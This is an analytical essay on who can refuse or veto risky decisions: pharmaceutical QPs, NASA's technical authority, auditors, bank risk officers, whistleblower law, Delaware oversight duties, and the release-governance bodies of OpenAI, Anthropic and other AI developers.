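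Fewer than a quarter of the members invited took part, and hypothetical decisions are easier than real ones. But the answers suggest that many QPs consider the consequences of refusing and do not think only of protecting themselves. They also show how a company could use a good reason for an exception to apply commercial pressure, since a company that will lose sales in a shortage can truthfully say that patients will suffer. Asking the authorities first is a sensible safeguard because they do not share the company's interest in the sales.

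Another way to reduce the cost of delay is to allow part of the activity. After Thresher sank, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive, rather than keeping the whole fleet in port, until it understood what had gone wrong. Sea trials before unrestricted operations work similarly. Managers have less to gain from overruling a refusal that restricts a submarine's depth by a few hundred feet than one that keeps it in port. This only works if restricting the activity lowers the risk, and there is no equivalent for an injection that may be contaminated.

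Companies can also respond to a strict veto by moving the decision elsewhere. The EU guards against this by applying the rule to each batch, wherever it is made. A medicine made outside the EU still needs certification by a QP in the EU. It normally also needs a full set of tests in a member state, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country. A drug maker therefore can't avoid the QP by moving production abroad, although it can stop selling the medicine in Europe.

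Of these rules, required assent has the best comparative evidence, which comes from Berg's study of mortgage applications. But the bank's software also held each referred loan until a risk manager decided, and the bank had set the cut-off for referral in advance, so the study cannot separate the effect of requiring a signature from the effect of holding loans by default. The case for strict evidence standards rests mainly on SUBSAFE's record and on accidents that happened where such standards were absent. The QP's personal duty has lasted half a century, which shows that an industry can operate under it, but not that it makes medicines safer than the American system does.

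Other countries may provide a better test. Citeline's *PIC/S Wants To Know* reports that an international association of 54 medicines inspectorates asked its non-EU members to consult on having designated company staff certify batches. This was the only provision of the EU's manufacturing rules that the association had earlier rejected. If some countries adopt it and others do not, researchers could compare how often faulty batches reach patients in each group, before and after the change.

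## What protects the person who refuses?

A rule that nothing proceeds without a signature works only if the signer dares to withhold it. But the company employs the signer, so it can dismiss them, cut their staff, reward them for agreeing, or keep their objection from anyone who might act on it.

A signer who thought only of money would refuse whenever refusing cost less than giving in. The Qualified Person (QP) in the earlier example stood to lose £30,000 on average by wrongly certifying a batch. Suppose refusing brings a 5% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost the QP £800,000 in future earnings. Refusing then costs £40,000 on average, so the QP signs. A rule that cuts the chance of dismissal to 2% lowers that cost to £16,000, and the QP refuses. Doubling the number of inspections would also lead the QP to refuse, by raising the expected cost of signing to £60,000. But protection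 from dismissal also makes people more willing to take the job, and a greater risk of punishment would discourage them.

### How NASA funded its checkers

In the early 1960s, NASA's human spaceflight programme paid for the office that checked its reliability. By 1963 the office had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the board recommended that NASA headquarters directly fund an independent technical authority.

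NASA at first followed this advice closely. Its chief engineer gave individual experts "technical warrants", each covering either an engineering discipline or a system such as the shuttle's propulsion. Warrant holders set the technical requirements and decided on exceptions. They could not work under a programme manager, and a central fund paid for their hours. On questions of human safety, their authority equalled the programme manager's, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

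In 2006 Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, began moving this authority into the existing engineering departments at the agency's centres. Engineers there answered to the centre directors, while programme managers had a separate chain of command that met theirs only at the top of the agency. Griffin argued in *The Role of Governance* that without this separation, either cost and schedule or technical perfection would always dominate. The change put authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but many of them also worked on the projects they were judging.

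Shuttle flight STS-121, in July 2006, was an early test. Programme managers decided to launch, and the engineering and safety side appealed because foam might come off the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps. The appeal reached Griffin, who let the launch go ahead, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely. Griffin thought the system had worked well, though he was judging his own decision, and one safe flight does not prove him right. Still, the objection reached the person in charge, which the objections before Challenger's launch had not.

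The separation later weakened, although the principle did not change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) covered the programmes building NASA's new Moon rocket, its crew capsule and their ground systems, and found that the officials responsible for independent engineering and safety oversight also had programme jobs that included managing resources. NASA replied that staff understood the arrangement and that it worked, but the agency separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) identified a similar conflict for the safety authority in the programme that oversaw Boeing's Starliner.

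Money became the larger problem in 2025. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $69.6 million for the technical authority, down from $196.1 million in 2024. The proposed cut was 65%, compared with 24% for NASA as a whole. A proportional cut would have left the technical authority about $148 million.

Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts to NASA in January 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Implementation of FY26 PBR* (2026). The account that funds the technical authority and much else received $3 billion instead of the $2.1 billion requested. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* reports that the White House has proposed cutting this account by a third in 2027.

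Restoring a team's budget may not bring its people back. The House Democrats describe an aircraft project that NASA began shutting down because the White House had proposed ending it. Congress then paid to continue it, but its staff had moved or left, and one of its two aircraft will never fly. A team of engineers who check other people's work could be just as hard to reassemble.

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1. The panel wants NASA's technical authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure and to have consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. NASA's workforce was expected to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces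 structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, which summarises the panel's annual report.

GAO (2026) reported in July that only two of NASA's 18 major projects in development had fallen further behind schedule in the past year, by a combined two months. This is weak evidence that oversight survived the staff cuts, because checkers with no time to raise objections don't cause delays either.

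In May 2026 the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became NASA's chief engineer, which NASA said would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". According to NASA, the directorates that run missions now report directly to the administrator, while the centre directors report to Kshatriya. So the chief engineer now has a higher rank and remains outside the line that runs the missions. But Kshatriya also has to oversee all the centres, which leaves less time to study a disputed valve or heat shield. The deputy chief engineer has retired, and NASA (2026) appointed the astronaut and engineer Christina Koch as acting deputy from 1 November.

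### Who should pay the checker?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors. The state required many plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant normally hired its own auditor, who could expect to lose the client for reporting bad results.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. At the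 end, independent teams measured pollution at plants in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. So at least 52 plants in every 100 exceeded the limit while their auditors reported that they met it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, which would reduce the 52 false reports to about ten.

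The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill or unusually dishonest auditors, caused most of the false reports. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Tirole's model of hidden favours suggests that both matter, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked.

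The experiment's outside auditors measured something that someone else could measure again the next week. A safety reviewer's estimate that a new product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster can't be checked that way. A large company could still copy parts of the design. For example, headquarters could assign reviewers to projects so that no project manager could pick a lenient one. It could also pay the reviewers from its own budget and have a second team repeat some of their tests. But headquarters would still want the products to ship, whereas Gujarat's pollution regulator had no stake in the plants' profits.

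### Dismissal and pay

Under EU law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk unless the board, in its supervisory role, approves first. An executive who wants to get rid of a difficult risk officer therefore has to give reasons to directors who do not run the business. The chief executive of HBOS said he alone decided to dismiss Paul Moore, which this rule would not allow.

The rule only requires the board to approve the risk officer's removal. Directors can agree to it because they share the chief executive's plans for growth or have heard only the chief executive's side. An executive can also leave the risk officer in place and cut the department's staff, or make the job so unpleasant that the officer resigns. When a board blocks a dismissal, neither side has much reason to publicise it, so it is hard to measure how often the rule works.

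EU law also requires banks to pay control staff according to the objectives of their own function, independently of the results of the business areas they check. Suppose a risk officer's €200,000 bonus is proportional to the profits of the property lending division. Refusing a loan that would have raised those profits by 10% costs the officer €20,000. If the bonus depends instead on the whole bank's profits, which the loan would have raised by 1%, the refusal costs €2,000. If it depends on how accurately the officer predicts defaults, the refusal costs nothing.

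A CRO's pay is harder to separate from the results of the business areas under review, because the CRO checks every part of the bank. A bonus linked to the whole bank's profits depends partly on those areas, even if no single division can influence it. Shares in the bank create a similar difficulty, although shares that the CRO cannot sell for several years may also encourage caution.

Europe's data protection officers have broader protection from dismissal than bank risk officers, but less power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies, and many companies that handle sensitive data or track people on a large scale, to appoint one. The officer monitors compliance, advises the organisation and deals with the regulator. The employer may not instruct the officer how to do these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing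 them. It must also provide the necessary resources and let the officer report directly to the highest level of management. But the GDPR gives the officer no right to stop a product, so managers can reject the advice and proceed.

If an employer is banned from dismissing people for doing their job, it can still argue that it had a different reason. HBOS and GSK both said that the employees who had warned them were redundant. German law largely avoids this argument for data protection officers. A company that must have one can dismiss that person only for serious cause, both during the appointment and for a year after it ends.

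The EU's Court of Justice considered the German rule in 2022, after Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside provider. The court held that a country may protect these officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as employers can still remove an officer who no longer has the necessary skills or does not do the job properly.

### Making one manager answerable

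The UK's Senior Managers Regime takes the opposite approach and mainly makes giving in riskier. It began for banks in 2016, after the parliamentary inquiries that followed the financial crisis, and later spread to most other financial firms. Regulators must approve people before they take certain senior jobs, including chief risk officer, head of compliance and money-laundering reporting officer. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

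The regulators can fine a senior manager or ban them from working in finance if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It dropped this idea before the regime began, so the regulators must prove that the manager failed to take them.

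A written statement of responsibilities makes it harder for each of several bodies to leave a decision to the others, as may have happened at Credit Suisse. Heads of business units must have one too, which matters at least as much to a risk officer, because an executive who overrules a documented warning creates evidence that could end their career. Even a CRO with no veto can therefore make a refusal risky to ignore.

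Evidence of the regime's effects is mostly opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, most firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have reasons to speak well of a regime to their regulator, and new rules on bonuses and capital introduced in the same years could explain some of any improvement.

The regulators have rarely punished senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower whose letters criticised a colleague Staley had recruited. He kept his job for another three years. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. Many customers lost access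 to their accounts after the move. The small number of cases could mean that managers have become careful, or that they have little to fear.

The government and regulators are making the regime lighter. They began a review in December 2022, and the regulators announced the first changes on 22 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The aim is to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping individual accountability, as HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains. The next changes depend on legislation. They would remove from the main statute the part of the regime that makes firms certify less senior staff every year, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026).

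Most of these changes concern paperwork and leave the personal duty in place. One of them, in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), could matter to risk officers because it revises the "12-week rule" on temporary cover for a senior manager. When a CRO leaves unexpectedly, the bank needs a stand-in quickly, but the longer an unapproved one can serve, the longer the bank can go without a risk officer the regulator has vetted.

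### Going over a manager's head

A refusal has little force if it goes no further than the manager who wants the product. According to the European Banking Authority, EU law therefore lets a bank's risk function report directly to the board in its supervisory role, independently of senior managers. Paul Moore's boss reprimanded him for suggesting something similar. Direct access gives directors information that the chief executive might have softened, but it does not oblige them to act on it.

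Anti-money-laundering officers can go further, because the law requires them to report outside the company. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act, bank staff who suspect money laundering tell a nominated officer. If the officer then knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, the officer must inform the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. If a chief executive asks the officer to stay silent, the officer can refuse on the grounds that silence would risk prison.

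The officer can also stop a payment. If the bank needs the agency's consent to proceed, the officer must not allow the payment until the agency agrees or seven working days pass without a reply. If the agency refuses within that time, the bank must normally wait up to another 31 days.

Most refusals concern risks that no law requires anyone to report, and staff who disclose them outside the company do so at their own risk. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In the 2007 version of the paper, employees had revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 6%. The shares changed a little in later versions, but employees still revealed more frauds than the auditors or the SEC, even though both were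 responsible for looking for them.

Employees who blew the whistle usually suffered for it. In the published version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the whistleblowers whose names were known said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Drawing on an earlier version, ProMarket adds that colleagues and friends often shunned them and that personal attacks could make it hard to find another job.

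Retaliation seems to be less common among people who report ordinary misconduct. In a 2011 survey of US workers described by the CFA Institute, 45% had seen wrongdoing, 65% of those had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. This rate is lower than the one in the study of frauds partly because that study covers only cases serious enough to become public. Cases where managers listened to a warning and fixed the problem would appear in the survey but not in the study. Of those in the survey who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46% cited fear of retaliation as a reason.

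A risk officer is more exposed than most whistleblowers because a refusal has their name on it, and the law often protects them poorly. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation against people who report breaches of securities law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this ban covers only those who have reported to the SEC. A risk officer who follows the company's own procedure and goes no further has to rely on an older law with weaker remedies.

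EU law requires less proof from whistleblowers. Under a 2019 directive, once a whistleblower shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had another, justified reason. In ordinary dismissal cases, employees bear the burden of proof, much as Lund thought that Thiokol had to prove the shuttle unsafe. The directive shifts that burden to the employer, which holds the emails and personnel files.

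Money can also compensate people for what they lose. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. Cheryl Eckard received about $96 million from the GSK settlement. The act applies mainly to companies that sell to the government, including much of the health care industry. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between industries could explain part of the gap. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

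The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Compliance and audit staff generally qualify only if they first report internally and then wait 120 days, or if investors face serious harm. The rule is meant to stop them from collecting awards for information the company already pays them to find, but it also gives the company four months to correct the problem or retaliate against them.

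### What directors have to find out

American company law gives directors a reason to listen to the people who refuse. Most large US companies have long been incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up but consciously ignore its warnings. This duty comes from a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. For the next two decades, shareholders hardly ever won such claims.

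*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the claims easier to bring. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. For years, managers had received test results showing contamination. But the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and managers had no procedure for passing the results on. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company whose only product is ice cream, as Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains. Blue Bell had complied with many food regulations, but this did not mean its directors were monitoring safety.

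In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes shareholders' allegations that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, and ignored warning signs between that crash and the second. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and managers decided for themselves what to tell the directors about it. Zurn let these claims against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

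The ruling came before any trial, so Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid, which weakens the threat of personal liability. But Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from the employees who approve aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

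The duty mostly protects a safety officer's access to the board. Directors who have never asked about safety risk liability, so they have a reason to put it on the agenda and record what they heard. If they listen to a refusal, discuss it in good faith and approve the launch anyway, a court will usually treat this as a business judgement, even if the launch ends badly. Delaware law therefore makes it riskier to bypass the board but does little to stop the board from overruling the officer. It also leaves enforcement to shareholders, who can sue for the company's losses but not for the harm to passengers.

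In 2023 another Delaware judge held, in a case about McDonald's, that senior officers also have a duty of oversight. They must look for serious problems within their own areas and report them upwards. A head of safety who keeps a warning from the board to please the chief executive could now face a lawsuit.

### What protection costs

Protected staff may stop hearing about problems, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A reviewer who works in another building and reports to a different boss is easy to keep uninformed. NASA's warrant holders were the most clearly independent of its programmes, but the engineers who replaced them had more direct contact with the work. EU banking law requires the risk function to be both independent of the business and actively involved in all material decisions about managing risk.

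One possible solution is to require review before a deal can go ahead. At Berg's mortgage lender, risk managers had to read the file before a loan could proceed, so they did not need to be on friendly terms with the loan officers to learn what was in it. This works less well when the important facts are not yet in any file, as with Boisjoly's impression of the soot from shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Hiring reviewers who have done the work themselves can partly make up for this, though they may share the business side's assumptions.

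Personal liability may also deter capable people, who can avoid the risk of a fine or a ban by working elsewhere, and leave the job to people with fewer choices. The complaints behind the UK's reforms were about administrative burden. Firms found the regime broadly effective but thought its approvals, certification and administration were unnecessarily burdensome, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). These complaints do not show whether good candidates stayed away, since people who never applied for a job do not answer consultations about it.

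There is better evidence that liability encourages box-ticking. UK firms send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2019 that fear of prosecution led firms to submit many reports of little use to investigators. An officer may go to prison for failing to report a criminal payment but loses nothing by reporting a harmless one. The agency then has to search through all the reports for the few that matter.

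Liability works best when the person who bears it can prevent the harm. If a company makes a safety officer responsible but lets the chief executive decide every launch, the officer can be blamed for launches they had no power to stop. A sensible candidate would turn that job down. The UK regime reduces this danger by making the executives who run the business answerable for their own areas. A risk officer who objected in writing and was overruled therefore has a good defence, and the executive who went ahead has to defend the decision.

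## What power do AI companies' safety bodies have to stop a model?

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a second official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve. These are the written rules of the two companies:

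| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates a model? | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Company specialists, who draft a Risk Report |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; other staff comment on the draft |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust |
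| Who can reverse the decision? | The board, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The board, through its ordinary power over executives |
| Who changes the rules? | The chief executive or designee, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research have reached a "High" or "Critical" level. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards.

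The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept any remaining risk and decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". If the group concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak, the chief executive can still launch it without breaking the framework's decision-making rules. Those rules give the group no right to take its objection to the board.

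Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and controls the resources for safeguards. But the group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This makes it harder for a product team to avoid a review by calling a launch a "preview".

There is also a dispute over who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

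The Safety and Security Committee has much more power than the advisory group. When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the board, and its members included chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September.

The committee's present powers come largely from charity regulators. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had spent a year reviewing the plan. OpenAI agreed to keep the committee within the Foundation and to let it require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can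 attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which would include dissolving the committee.

The committee has a real veto on paper, but a release can go ahead without its approval unless it steps in, so it has to learn of a problem in time. The chair's access to board meetings helps, although a dispute between testers and a product team may never reach the board.

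The committee's independence also depends on who belongs to it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation says that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has joined, but its announcement does not list the other members. Christiano will also be a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. He advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

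In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026), Fried and Reiter noted that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security. But directors on both boards also approve the company's business plans, and they may find it hard to disregard those plans when stopping a model would disrupt them.

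### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, which is a firmer rule than the *Preparedness Framework*'s. But it creates no new decision-maker and refers readers to the older framework for details of who approves a release. In the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a duty of "systemic risk oversight" but no stated right to stop a model.

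The Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose changes to the new framework, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* had promised a safety framework for launches that the committee would approve. The two documents have different purposes, so the committee has not necessarily lost any power. But neither of OpenAI's current frameworks requires the committee's consent before the company loosens its rules.

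OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But on 1 September, the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

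OpenAI changed some rules sooner. In August it made continuous monitoring mandatory for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that this takes about 20% more computing power. With a fixed rule, safety staff do not have to argue for monitoring each time, but a manager under pressure has an incentive to seek an exception to avoid the extra computing.

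In late September OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was still working on a framework for this.

### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each report, company specialists assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must then approve the report, and they make the "ultimate determination" on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Between reports, the officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions.

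This looks like required assent, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two. If both must agree, the officer can hold back a model by refusing to approve it. The policy does not specify who can dismiss the officer or on what grounds, so the refusal might last only until the officer is dismissed.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and may receive complaints that someone has broken it. The US Navy separates these roles in its submarine safety programme. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is probably harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee, but is also likely to own a lot of shares and to want the company's research to succeed.

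Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a Risk Report only after it has been approved. They must approve it themselves if a "major role" in the case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. For example, Anthropic might argue that a model adds little danger because a rival already sells an equally capable one. This safeguard covers an argument that is especially tempting under commercial pressure. But the policy does not say who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and executives who want to avoid a board vote could describe its role as minor.

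The Trust's main power is to appoint Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

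Fried and Reiter explain that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed, a power they call a "kill switch". They regard this as an advantage over OpenAI's structure, because people who answer to nobody may damage both the company and its mission. But the power also weakens the Trust as a check, since a refusal that cost investors billions would give them a reason to abolish it.

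Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation. They can report anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one director. Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report, so an executive who misrepresented the evidence would risk being caught. But an employee who thinks a release is too dangerous has no breach to report if the policy permits it.

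### From fixed limits to arguments

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy replaces that commitment with public goals, Risk Reports and some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If competitors have such models and can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures, again delaying if necessary. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

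Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. This resembles Bouvard and Lee's model of financial firms. Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid because it could not predict what future models would need.

But the change makes refusing harder. An officer who could once have pointed to a missing safeguard, as the Navy's reviewers can point to a missing record, may now have to win an argument about costs, benefits and what rivals are doing. Anthropic's old commitment was, however, less firm than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

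### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed a model that reached a "critical capability level" to go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. The framework named several such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads. It did not assign the decision to any one of them, so it was unclear whose refusal could stop a release.

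Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, had senior managers review the risk assessments. Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk and to stop developing one it rated critical. This would be a strict limit, except that the managers who wanted the product could also decide its rating. In August 2025, xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, but described no separate committee to approve releases.

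### How the companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the written rules. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

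The governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A company scored points for having an executive risk officer, for example, or for involving internal auditors. The researchers also looked for a board committee responsible for risk, leaders who stressed safety, and ways for staff to speak up.

Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best of the 12 companies' practices on each criterion would have scored 75%, the largest such gap in the study. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, while some of the science of measuring AI risk does not exist yet.

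Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, scored 25% each, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto at most companies.

These percentages depend on the researchers' choice of ideal, which SaferAI had helped develop in an earlier paper. Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the absolute scores, though they also involve judgement. The researchers scored companies' written commitments and acknowledged that actual practice might differ. A company would score badly if its veto was strong but unwritten, and well if it had an officer who was impressive on paper but ignored in practice. US banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer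 after 2010 showed no measurable fall in risk, so a higher score would not necessarily make a company safer.

Several rules have changed since the study. Anthropic gave its Trust more powers and expanded its channels for reporting breaches, which would probably help its governance score, but it also dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry. Anthropic's policy now formally includes such comparisons, although the board and the Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on them. OpenAI's framework already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than the rival.

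### What the law requires

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's section on responsibility resembles the three lines model. A company must assign people to own the risks, to support and monitor how the owners manage them, to give assurance that the process works, and to oversee it at board level. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, which would make it harder to openly deny a safety team resources.

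The code also calls for staff who assess risks to have enough independence to judge them fairly, and it bars retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. But a company can follow the code and still let its chief executive overrule all of these people. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign and must show another way that it complies with the act. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

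California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. It does not specify who must be able to stop a release. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. Because a company could be fined for ignoring a veto it promised, but not for failing to promise one, the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

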